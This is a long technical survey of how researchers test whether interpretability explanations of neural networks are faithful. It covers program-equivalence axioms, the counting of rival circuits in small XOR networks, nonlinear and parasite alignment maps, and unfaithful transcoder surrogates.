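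The test requires dividing the network and the program into the same number of steps. After each step *i*, an *abstraction function* αᵢ turns the network's state into a program value, and a *concretization function* γᵢ turns a program value back into a network state. In the table, Tᵢ is the network's first *i* steps, Rᵢ is its remaining steps, pᵢ is the program's step *i*, and Pᵢ is the program's first *i* steps. T is the whole network, and α₀ translates the input.

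| Axiom | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = Pᵢ(α₀(x)) | Network and program, run separately from the start, reach matching values |
| 2. Component equivalence | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = pᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))) | One step of the program, given the network's previous state, reaches the matching value |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | T(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(Pᵢ(α₀(x)))) | The program runs the first steps, the network finishes, and the output is unchanged |
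| 4. Component replaceability | T(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(pᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))))) | The program replaces one step of the network, and the output is unchanged |

At every step, each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for a random input x. To estimate ε, the tester tests a sample of inputs and counts the violations. Palumbo and colleagues report the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent Clopper-Pearson confidence interval. With no violations in *n* tests, this bound is about 3/*n*, as for output tests.

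The two-unit network shows why equivalence and replaceability need separate tests. A program that computes x − y in its first step and drops the sign in its second passes Axioms 3 and 4 on every Boolean input. It passes because γ can map 1 and −1 to the hidden state for "one input on" and 0 to the state for "none on", and the network then produces the right output from either state. But no abstraction function can recover both 1 and −1 from the same hidden state, so Axiom 1 fails on at least one of the four inputs.

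Program O, however, satisfies all four axioms with no errors, even when the tester reads the output as a number. Testing each axiom involves following a single input through the network and the program, which never creates the mixed states in which O and the network disagree. Interchange interventions do create these states, but they don't compare internal values directly. Neither test replaces the other, and Palumbo and colleagues call the two approaches complementary.

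What the axioms can detect also depends on which translation functions are allowed. Palumbo and colleagues discuss a computation on positive numbers that uses 1/x where the hypothesis has x. Each value determines the other, so scrubbing and interchange interventions can't distinguish the two accounts. The axioms can distinguish them if α and γ must be linear, but not if α can compute a reciprocal, in which case the translation does part of the computation instead of the program.

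### Satisfiability and modular addition

Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a list of clauses can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Each clause has two parts, as in "A or not B", and is true if at least one part is. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables. The network had a width of 128, one attention head in the first layer, four in the second and 512 units in each MLP. It got 99.76 per cent of the test formulas right.

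Their program has three steps. The first layer parses the string into a list of clauses. In the second layer, 34 of the MLP's units check whether particular assignments satisfy the formula. The rest of the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these units is active. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so a network of this size can check them all.

Palumbo and colleagues wrote two versions of the middle step. In the simple version, a unit becomes active if the formula is true under any assignment on a short list. In the detailed version, a small decision tree, which can also take account of assignments that make the unit less active, predicts each unit's state. These are the error rates ε on 80,000 test formulas:

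| Step | Axiom 1 | Axiom 2 | Axiom 3 | Axiom 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read clauses | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Check assignments, simple lists | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Check assignments, decision trees | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Final OR, after simple lists | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Final OR, after decision trees | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The simple version predicts the network's final answer better than the decision trees do, but it is much worse at predicting what the units do. A tester who looked only at outputs would therefore choose the less accurate account of the internal steps. The 18.2 per cent figure is strict because it counts a formula as a mismatch if the program gets any of the 34 units wrong. If the errors were independent, the error rate would be about 0.6 per cent per unit.

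Some of the good results depend on choices in the translation. The first step matches perfectly only if "A or B" and "B or A" count as the same clause, which is reasonable because they mean the same thing. If order counts, the error rate rises to 84.9 per cent. The final OR needs a larger allowance. The abstraction function treats a unit as active if its value is above 0.5, but the concretization function sets active units to 2. Without this boost, replacing the middle step changes the network's answer on 24.9 per cent of formulas with the decision trees and 13.5 per cent with the simple lists. In the network, several moderately active units may have to add up before the answer becomes "satisfiable", and a plain OR leaves this out.

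Testing each step separately can miss errors that build up. If every step has an error rate of ε, the error rate of the first *i* steps together is only guaranteed to be at most *i*ε, which is useless as a bound once *i* reaches 1/ε. To show this build-up, Palumbo and colleagues replaced each clause from the program's first step with a random clause 1 per cent of the time. The component test results for the later steps didn't change, because those tests start from the network's own state. The error rate in the prefix test for the final answer rose from 1.3 to about 3.2 per cent. Error rates can also fall from one step to the next. In the undisturbed program with decision trees, the rate falls from 18.2 per cent after the middle step to 1.3 per cent at the end, because the OR often gives the same answer even if one unit is wrong.

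Their other case study uses a network with a single transformer block, which Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The proposed program converts the numbers *a* and *b* into sines and cosines at five frequencies and combines these into the sine and cosine of the sum. For every possible answer *c*, it then adds up five values of cos(w(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where w depends on the frequency. The total is highest when *c* is correct.

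Nanda and colleagues had given evidence similar to what Axioms 2 and 4 require, but none for Axioms 1 and 3. Palumbo and colleagues found no violations of the four axioms, which puts ε at an estimated 0.0335 per cent. The network has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so a tester could run them all and replace the estimate with an exact count.

The perfect score is weaker evidence about the internal values than it seems. The program's intermediate values are continuous, but the axioms require exact matches, so Palumbo and colleagues treated two states after the second step as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed. Comparing internal values this way is close to running another output test. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, ε was 1 for Axioms 1 and 2, the worst possible result. They acknowledge that their definition of equality limits what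 these two axioms can establish.

Redundancy can cause both axioms and interventions to miss errors. If two parts of a network carry the same information and the next step needs only one of them, replacing either part alone may have no effect, even if the program is wrong about both. Palumbo and colleagues outline an axiom that replaces several parts at once, but there are too many combinations to check efficiently.

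They also sketch how their axioms could apply to a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences by choosing between two names. They didn't run the full test, because the published description doesn't specify how heads with the same function combine their information, or whether the signal that suppresses the repeated name represents the name itself, its position or both. A tester would have to settle these details before writing the circuit as a program with values to compare.

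## Incompatible programs that pass the same tests

In the previous section, program O, which returns *either* AND NOT *both*, matched the two-unit network's numerical output on only 20 of 32 swaps. That test used an alignment map in which the left-hand unit stood for *either*, and other maps give different scores.

The two units have values h₁ and h₂. On Boolean inputs, h₁ − h₂ equals x OR y, so a tester can let h₁ − h₂ stand for *either* and h₂ for *both*. To swap *either*, the tester replaces h₁ − h₂ with its value from the source run, keeps h₂, and computes the new h₁. O now matches the network on 30 of the 32 swaps. Both failures combine *either* = 0 with *both* = 1, which no input produces. In that case h₁ = h₂ = 1, and the network outputs −1 while O outputs 0.

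The tester can fix this too by making an exception for that one combination and using the state h₁ = 4, h₂ = 2 to represent it. No input puts the network in this state, but the network's output there is 4 − 2 × 2 = 0, which is what O requires.

| What stands for *either* | Swaps on which O matches the network |
|---|---|
| h₁ | 20 of 32 |
| h₁ − h₂ | 30 of 32 |
| h₁ − h₂, with one exception | 32 of 32 |

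Program C, which returns *count* − 2 × *both*, also passes all 32 swaps with the original map. The two programs differ on what the network stores, but interchange intervention accuracy does not distinguish them. Both are still behaviourally sound on the four inputs, but it is uncertain whether either is the network's own algorithm.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how common this problem is, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They call an explanation *identifiable*, a term from statistics, if it is the only one that passes the tests. Their main example is a network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. The network has two hidden layers of three units each, with 18 connections in total.

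In one search, Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit as its own network, with everything outside it removed, and kept the perfect ones, which always gave the right answer. For each unit in these circuits, they then looked for logic gates that fit its activations. A gate fits if some cut-off separates the inputs for which the gate gives 1 from those for which it gives 0. In the two-unit network, h₁ can be 0, 1 or 2. A cut-off between 0 and 1 makes the unit an OR gate, and one between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. The AND reading fails because the other unit is also an AND gate, and XOR cannot be computed from two copies of AND. The two-unit network therefore has only one reading of this kind. The trained network had 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in total.

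The other search started from programs. There are 56 formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and NOT and are at most three levels deep. Méloux and colleagues picked two candidate algorithms by hand and tried mapping their intermediate gates to every possible subset of the network's units. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including several for each algorithm, not counting mappings contained in larger ones.

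These totals leave out many possibilities. The circuit search left out gates spread over several units, and the mapping search covered only two algorithms. Neither counted swapping the labels 0 and 1 as a new explanation. But the totals may exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by a single connection. The circuit test compares yes-or-no answers, so it can't distinguish programs that differ only in their numerical outputs. Removing the rest of the network may also put the remaining units in states they never normally reach, which was Redwood Research's objection to setting activations to zero. Some of the 85 circuits may be redundant routes that operate at once, which would make them parts of one explanation rather than competing explanations.

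Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks with different starting weights, different gates and hidden layers of two to five units. To keep the work manageable, they considered only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network's components. Excluding networks for which the search found nothing, the median number of circuit readings still rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

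Training a network on several gates at once reduced both counts. In networks of width three, the counts fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, then showed no clear change. Méloux and colleagues had expected a decline because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks, so they may be less ambiguous than a network of the same size that computes only XOR, but they are also vastly larger than the networks in this experiment.

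The largest network in the study had about 117,000 weights and distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Méloux and colleagues could enumerate circuits only in its last few layers, which are about as small as the XOR network, and found 3,209. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209, because that circuit can be combined with each one in the last layers. The ambiguity therefore remains when a small network is part of a larger one trained on real images. Whether it persists in language models is an open question, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge.

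All 56 formulas are exact on the four Boolean inputs, so having 55 alternatives does not make any of them behaviourally unsound.

### Why a free map fits any program

The exception in O's alignment map has a general version. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any one-to-one function of a layer's state, a program passes every interchange intervention under five assumptions:

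- There are at most countably many inputs, as with text or digital images.
- No two inputs put a layer in the same state.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some state of the layer leads to that answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the program's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly, so its answers agree with the program's.

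The proof builds the map in two stages. The first stage covers states that arise without any swap in the layer. There are only countably many of these, and each coordinate can take uncountably many values, so the map can give each state a code in which any single coordinate identifies the whole state. Since no two inputs share a state, that coordinate also identifies the input, which is enough to calculate any variable of the program.

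In the second stage, swapping one coordinate produces a mixed code in which that coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. Together, they determine what the program would output after the same swap. The map converts the mixed code into a state from which the network gives that output. Such states exist by the third assumption, and there are enough of them to give every mixed code its own. The map therefore acts as a very large lookup table that determines the program's output, and the later layers only turn the chosen state into an answer.

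The fifth assumption limits the result to programs that already give the right answers, although Sutter and colleagues summarize it as showing that any network can be mapped to any algorithm. For these programs, a test with unrestricted maps adds nothing to a comparison of outputs, because every behaviourally sound program passes, whatever its intermediate steps.

The second assumption can also fail. The two-unit network is in the same state for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no map, however complicated, can recover x − y from that state. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights almost surely satisfy the assumption if rounding is ignored. They also found no violations in the small networks they tested.

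### High scores from networks that can't do the task

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried three kinds of map. Identity maps assign whole units to variables. Linear maps are essentially the rotations used in distributed alignment search. Nonlinear maps are neural networks built to be reversible.

The first task, which Geiger and colleagues had used, was to compare two pairs of objects. The network had three layers of 16 units and was right more than 99 per cent of the time. Identity maps generally did worst at matching it to a program that first compares the objects within each pair. Linear maps did well in the earlier layers but much worse in the third, which would suggest that the third layer no longer stores the two comparisons separately. But nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly in every layer, so that conclusion depends on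 the choice of map. They even scored over 80 per cent on networks with random weights, where guessing would get about half right.

Not every program could be fitted in practice. A program that copies the first object and works out the answer later stayed near 50 per cent with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their nonlinear maps, since the first object does seem recoverable from the network's state.

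The second task used Pythia, a family of language models released at many sizes and stages of training. The model has to complete text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The program has one variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. The models tested had 31 to 410 million parameters, and only those with at least 160 million learned the task. Nonlinear maps nevertheless aligned the program perfectly with randomly initialized models of every size. They aligned it less well with the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models.

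These perfect scores are possible only because the test pairs different inputs. When the source and base are the same, the model gives its usual wrong answer. An untrained model that answers correctly after a swap must be getting the answer from the map. Reporting match accuracy alongside the intervention score can reveal this.

Sutter and colleagues also tracked the scores as the 410-million-parameter model trained. It began learning the task at around step 3,000. The largest nonlinear map, with eight layers, scored almost perfectly from the start, while the linear map improved roughly in step with the model. This makes the linear map look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

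A clearer warning was the map's low score on test sentences with names that were absent from its training data. The map had learned something about particular names rather than a general rule for telling ABAB from ABBA.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Linear maps can also mislead. Suppose a network receives a number x and stores it in three units as (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals x. Only the third unit carries x to the output, because the first stores x but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected but always 0.

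Take x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, and replace the part of the base state that lies along the diagonal between the first two units with the same part of the source state. This part is 4/√2 larger in the source, so the replacement adds 2 to each of the two units. The state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the diagonal stored x. But replacing both units with their source values has no effect on the output, because the second unit is 0 in both runs. The diagonal replacement changes the output because it moves part of the first unit's change into the second unit, which is normally 0.

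In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) use the term *interpretability illusion* for a swap that has exactly the intended effect on the output but achieves it through a dormant pathway. They found an example in the task of choosing between two names, where swapping along one direction in an MLP layer changed the model's predictions considerably but swapping the whole layer did not. The problem also affects subspaces with more than one dimension. They conclude that a successful swap is not enough evidence on its own to call the subspace faithful to the model.

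Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the label "illusion". They argue that its technical definition also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the illusions found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. Much of the disagreement concerns the *null space*, the directions in which a state can change without affecting the output. Wu and colleagues argue that a genuine representation may lie partly in the null space. For example, if a network stores x in two units as (x, x) and reads only the first, it is natural to say that x is stored along the diagonal between them, even though the second unit has no effect on the output. They also point out that an explanation found by distributed alignment search can still predict and control the network's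 behaviour.

The two small examples suggest that each side is partly right. A swap in the two-unit case produces (5, 5), the network's ordinary state for x = 5, while the three-unit case produces (3, 2, 1), which no input produces. A unit with no effect on the output can't be what makes the three-unit case misleading, because both diagonals include one. But unusual states aren't always a sign of error, since Program C is right about the two-unit XOR network even in states that only swaps can create. Atticus Geiger, who developed distributed alignment search with colleagues, is an author of both papers.

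### Parasite features

The swap in the three-unit example needs a silent unit and one with no connection to the output. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can create a similar effect from two directions that the network uses normally, but for unrelated purposes. One direction separates the inputs into groups, and the other steers the output. The map joins them, so that a difference along the first produces a change along the second. The paper calls the result a *parasite feature*.

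Their first example is a made-up rule of grammar, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs ("the woman next to the counter are"). No competent language model follows this rule. But a model may have a direction *d* that separates masculine from feminine subjects, and another direction *s* that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. If the two directions are at right angles, a linear map can combine them into one coordinate, and swapping that coordinate has this effect:

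s after the swap = s(source) + K × (d(source) − d(base))

The map determines the number K. Suppose *d* is between −1.5 and −1 for masculine subjects and between 1 and 1.5 for feminine ones. Verbs are singular when *s* is below −1 and plural when it is above 1, and every test sentence starts at −3. With K = 3, replacing a masculine subject's coordinate with a feminine subject's coordinate raises *s* by at least 6, to 3 or more, so the verb becomes plural. Replacing it with another masculine subject's coordinate changes *s* by at most 1.5, so the verb stays singular.

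K must be large enough to change the verb when the genders differ and small enough not to change it when they are the same. In this example, any value between 2 and 4 works. The paper's main theorem requires the groups to be far enough apart, and compact enough, for a suitable K to exist. A second theorem, with stricter conditions, covers rotations.

A comparison of outputs would still expose the grammar rule, because without a swap the model gives a woman a singular verb.

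In the paper's other main example, comparing outputs doesn't help. Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, gets 99.1 per cent of two-digit additions right. A plausible program for addition has a variable that records whether to carry a one from the units to the tens. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which needs no carry, replacing the base's value of this variable with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter, Yao and colleagues couldn't find such a variable using rotations alone. When they allowed a general linear transformation of two coordinates after the rotation, the swaps worked well in many layers. The same kind of map had produced strong effects for the made-up grammar rule in a Pythia model with one billion parameters.

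To find out what the map was doing, they moved the model's state to many points in the two-dimensional space it had found and recorded how the output changed. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For carrying, the inputs lay in a region where the answer didn't change. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but the answer changed by ten along the diagonal at right angles to it.

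Removing both dimensions from the model's state lowered accuracy on the additions from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, whereas removing random pairs left it at 99.12 per cent on average. About 45 per cent of sums with random final digits need a carry, so accuracy should have fallen much further if the model relied on these dimensions to store the carry. The evidence isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. Llama may also represent the carry in some other way, perhaps a nonlinear one.

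Sutter, Yao and colleagues regard the illusions described by Makelov and colleagues as a special case of parasite features. Their definition is incomplete because it requires the two directions to be "causally independent", a term for which they give sufficient conditions but no full definition. For gender and verb number, independence is obvious from English grammar. For carrying, it has to be inferred from the geometry and the removal test. Unlike the grammar rule, carrying is also something a model that adds correctly might really do.

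### When two programs count as the same

Some of the alternatives that Méloux and colleagues counted may be the same program in different notation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

By this criterion, C and O are different if each variable has to match a single unit. A network could have a unit that gives 1 when at least one switch is on, another that gives 1 when both are on, and an output equal to the first minus the second, or to 0 if that is negative. This network implements O, but no single unit in it stores the count. If the maps are unrestricted, then under the assumptions of the free-map theorem, every network that performs a task implements every program for it, so all those programs would count as equivalent.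 Sun and Toneva also warn that ignoring the level of abstraction leads to pathological definitions of equivalence.

Nobody can list every network that implements a program, so researchers estimate equivalence by comparing pairs of networks. They make variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect its algorithm. Then they check whether a network's internal states are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of states are similar to the extent that a linear transformation can turn one into the other. The score is 1 if the other network is more similar half the time and 0 if it never is.

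The first test used transformers with known programs for checking whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four programs sorted the list and two counted its entries, and each program had 100 variants. Networks that shared a program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. All the networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, so their answers alone would hardly have distinguished them.

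Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models, with about 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, on the task of choosing between two names. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but the families also differ in design and training data, which could make their states less similar. To use the method, researchers must also know which parts of a network lie outside the circuit, and in a network with 85 perfect circuits, that depends on which circuit they choose. If two networks turn out to be equivalent, researchers can study the smaller one, but they still have to find its program.

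### Choosing among the survivors

One remedy is to restrict the alignment map. If each variable must match one unit, O fails the numerical test on the two-unit network, but so would a correct program for any network that spreads its values over several units. Rotations allow values to be spread over several units, and they didn't produce the false carry variable, although parasite features can still occur with them under stricter conditions. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the values are stored linearly. Without such a reason, there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Testing on unfamiliar inputs, such as new names, exposes maps that have memorized their training examples, but it wouldn't expose a parasite feature whose two directions also work for the new inputs.

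Another remedy is to prefer the simplest program. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for having one more unit than a completely different one. Which program is simplest can also depend on the language. C and O each have two intermediate variables, but C is shorter in a language with subtraction, while O is more natural in one with only logic gates. A short program may also need a complicated map, as the free-map theorem shows, so program length alone is a poor measure of how much has been explained.

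Méloux and colleagues suggest a third approach, which is to require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give causal reasons for anything it leaves out. They did not test whether this would leave only one explanation, but it would at least deal with redundancy, because an account of one XOR circuit would also have to explain what the other circuits do. The removal test on Llama applies the same idea to part of a network, since a program that relies on a carry variable should predict what happens when that variable is removed. This approach also needs a restriction on the map, because a free map can assign any state to any value. It takes much more work, and a complete account of a large network may be too long to read.

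The last option is to accept several explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Wu and colleagues defend distributed alignment search partly on these grounds. For someone who only needs outputs on a fixed domain, behavioural soundness is enough and the number of rival programs doesn't matter.

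Control is more demanding, because it depends on which interventions people plan to make. The engineer in the previous section, who switched off the right-hand unit, needed C to predict the result. O's special map wouldn't have helped, because the engineer was changing a physical unit, not a coordinate chosen to make O work. The carry variable in Llama has a similar limit. Swapping it can change the model's answer from 91 to 81, so it gives some control. But when the variable's two dimensions are removed, the model still carries in nearly every sum that needs it.

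## Surrogates that give the right answer by a different route

The tests in the last two sections need a program to start from, and nobody has one for most of what a language model does. Researchers therefore often train a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates all or part of the network, and treat its parts as the steps of a program. The surrogate may match the network's outputs but reach them through different steps.

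### Transcoders

The hardest parts of a language model to read are its MLPs, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A transcoder, the kind of surrogate used earlier on a tiny language model, imitates one MLP with many more units, only a few of which are active on any input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders for models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. If *x* is the MLP's input, a transcoder computes

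z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

output = W₂z + b₂

Each entry of *z* is the activity of one *feature*. A row of W₁ determines which inputs activate the feature, and a column of W₂ is what the feature adds to the output. Training minimizes

‖MLP(x) − output‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalizes differences from the MLP's output, and the second penalizes activity, so it favours explanations with few active features.

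A feature's direct effect on a feature in a later layer is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by a number that depends only on the weights. That number works like a line of a program that raises the later feature in proportion to the earlier one's activity. The weights can also show what a feature responds to. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the tokens with the strongest direct effect on it included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so it seems to detect Polish surnames.

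*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) extended the idea with *cross-layer transcoders*, in which a feature takes its input at one layer but can add to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. This shortens the explanation when a model repeats the same feature across layers. On one example prompt, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones.

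The resulting surrogate is far from behaviourally sound. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, with 10 million features, the most likely next token stayed the same in about half of the test cases. The test excluded cases that the original model got right with high confidence.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's error at each layer back in as a constant and hold the attention patterns fixed. The corrected surrogate then matches the model exactly on that prompt. It would match with any features, even meaningless ones, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. Ameisen and colleagues make the same point, and use the term *mechanistic faithfulness* for how similarly the surrogate and the model respond to perturbations.

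### A memorized case in place of a rule

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can go wrong even when the network is trivial. The network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two units per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each number is either 0 or drawn at random between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these examples recovers the network's own units almost exactly.

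Olah then made one particular input, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5 per cent of the training examples. The transcoder acquired a new feature, which adds this to the output:

p · ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

Here λ and *b* are constants set by training. The feature responds to *p* and supplies all three ones at once, while the ordinary features for the first three numbers change to stay off when the input is *p*. The network has no unit for *p* and processes each number separately, so the transcoder has memorized an input that the network did not.

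The training objective favors memorizing *p*. The faithful and memorized solutions both give the right output, but the faithful one has three active features on *p* and the memorized one has only one, so it incurs a smaller penalty on activity. Olah found that memorization depends on the product of how often *p* occurs and how heavily training penalizes activity.

The mistake appears at inputs near *p*. Suppose λ is 1 and *b* is 2, so the feature's activity at *p* is 1 and the output is right. If the first input falls to 0.9, the network returns 0.9, 1 and 1. The feature's activity also falls to 0.9, so the transcoder returns 0.9 in all three places unless another feature switches on.

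Olah's remedy uses this difference by comparing Jacobians. A layer's *Jacobian* is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At *p*, the first three rows and columns of the network's Jacobian have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, whereas the transcoder's have the same positive number in all nine places. Olah added a penalty for the squared difference between the two tables. Calculating whole tables would take a lot of computation for a large model, but comparing their effects on random directions takes much less and gives the same penalty on average.

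With this penalty, the memorized feature disappeared, although the ordinary features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted. Olah expects two difficulties in real models. A transcoder might imitate the right slopes with features that have large weights but are barely active. A perfect match may also be undesirable. Real models seem to spread one concept over several units that also help represent other concepts, so the Jacobian would contain traces of those other concepts, which a readable surrogate should leave out. Olah describes all of this as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it.

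### Two steps rewritten as one

Cross-layer transcoders have a further problem, which *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, demonstrates on a network with five units. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they knew the correct program. The inputs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are each 1 or −1, and the network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer has four units:

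e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If *a* and *b* differ, one of *e* and *f* is 1, and if *c* and *d* differ, one of *g* and *h* is 1. The final value *i* is therefore 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 inputs, with 32 features in each layer. When training penalized feature activity strongly enough, the transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and none from the second layer. Four of the eight each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true", and supplied both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected pairs that didn't differ.

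A formula shows how two steps can become a sum of single steps:

i′ = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(−a + b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(−a + b − c + d − 3)

Each term is 1 on one of the four "true" inputs and 0 on the other fifteen inputs, so i′ equals *i* on all 16. But i′ doesn't depend on *e*, *f*, *g* or *h*. It is a lookup table with four entries, while the network first compares each pair and then combines the results.

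The researchers trace the shortcut to the way training penalizes activity. In Ameisen and colleagues' scheme, the penalty for an active feature depends on its activity multiplied by the length of a single vector that joins its contributions to all layers. If a feature contributes equally to two layers instead of one, this length grows by a factor of √2, or about 41 per cent. The penalty levels off for large values, so its increase can be much smaller. Activating a separate feature in the second layer adds a whole new penalty, so once a first-layer feature is active, the total penalty is lower if that feature supplies the second layer's output as well.

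### Matching the network after every layer

Olah gives a reason to expect limited divergence. A transcoder has to reproduce the network's state after every layer, with only one nonlinear step to do it. Two sorting algorithms can produce the same sorted list in different ways, but if their memory contents also had to match after every step, they would probably be the same algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues likewise hope that matching each layer and training on varied data will reduce the problem, though they acknowledge that even zero training error would not rule it out.

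The reply is partly convincing for per-layer transcoders. In the Boolean network, a transcoder trained on the second layer alone used only *e* to *h*, as the network does. But the training objective did not require this, because the original inputs *a* to *d* are still available to the second layer, and the four terms of i′ would have been just as accurate and sparse. In Olah's example, a transcoder for a single layer memorized *p* even though it matched that layer's output.

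The sorting analogy does not hold for cross-layer transcoders. The surrogate of the Boolean network matches the network's state after each layer, but it calculates both states directly from the input. It resembles a program that computes every snapshot of the memory correctly from the original list, without using any snapshot to produce the next, and then displays them in order.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case in a real model. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders show Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder moves the Copenhagen features to layer 1 and no longer shows this reinforcement. If the model works the way the per-layer transcoders show, the cross-layer explanation omits part of the computation.

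### Evidence from language models

The ICML paper looked for the same collapse in real models. In GPT-2 small, which has about 120 million parameters, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma 2, which has about 2 billion parameters, nearly all of a cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the predicted token came from the first two layers, while the contribution of per-layer transcoders was spread across the layers. The Gemma 2 comparison is weaker because different groups trained the two kinds of transcoder.

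The two kinds of surrogate can also suggest different accounts of the same behaviour. The MIT licence, a standard text for free software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". When Gemma 2 predicts "sell", per-layer transcoders show general features for lists of present-tense verbs combining with features that favour forms of "sell". Weakening the relevant features changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features, and made the prediction look memorized. This suggests the cross-layer version missed something the model uses. But nobody knows the model's true program, and the researchers concede that the per-layer version could be the misleading one.

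Other evidence casts doubt on per-layer transcoders too. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, also compared Jacobians, in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two tables are proportional, instead of Olah's squared difference. A transcoder for one of the later layers scored about 0.3. Nearly all of that came from features that closely copy a single unit of the original MLP. The remaining features alone scored only about 0.05.

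Those remaining features also depended heavily on the transcoder's random starting weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders, each with a million features, that differed only in these weights. About 22,000 features had a close match in the other transcoder, and roughly half of these were copies of single units. A feature that depends on the transcoder's starting weights is a poor candidate for a step in the network's computation.

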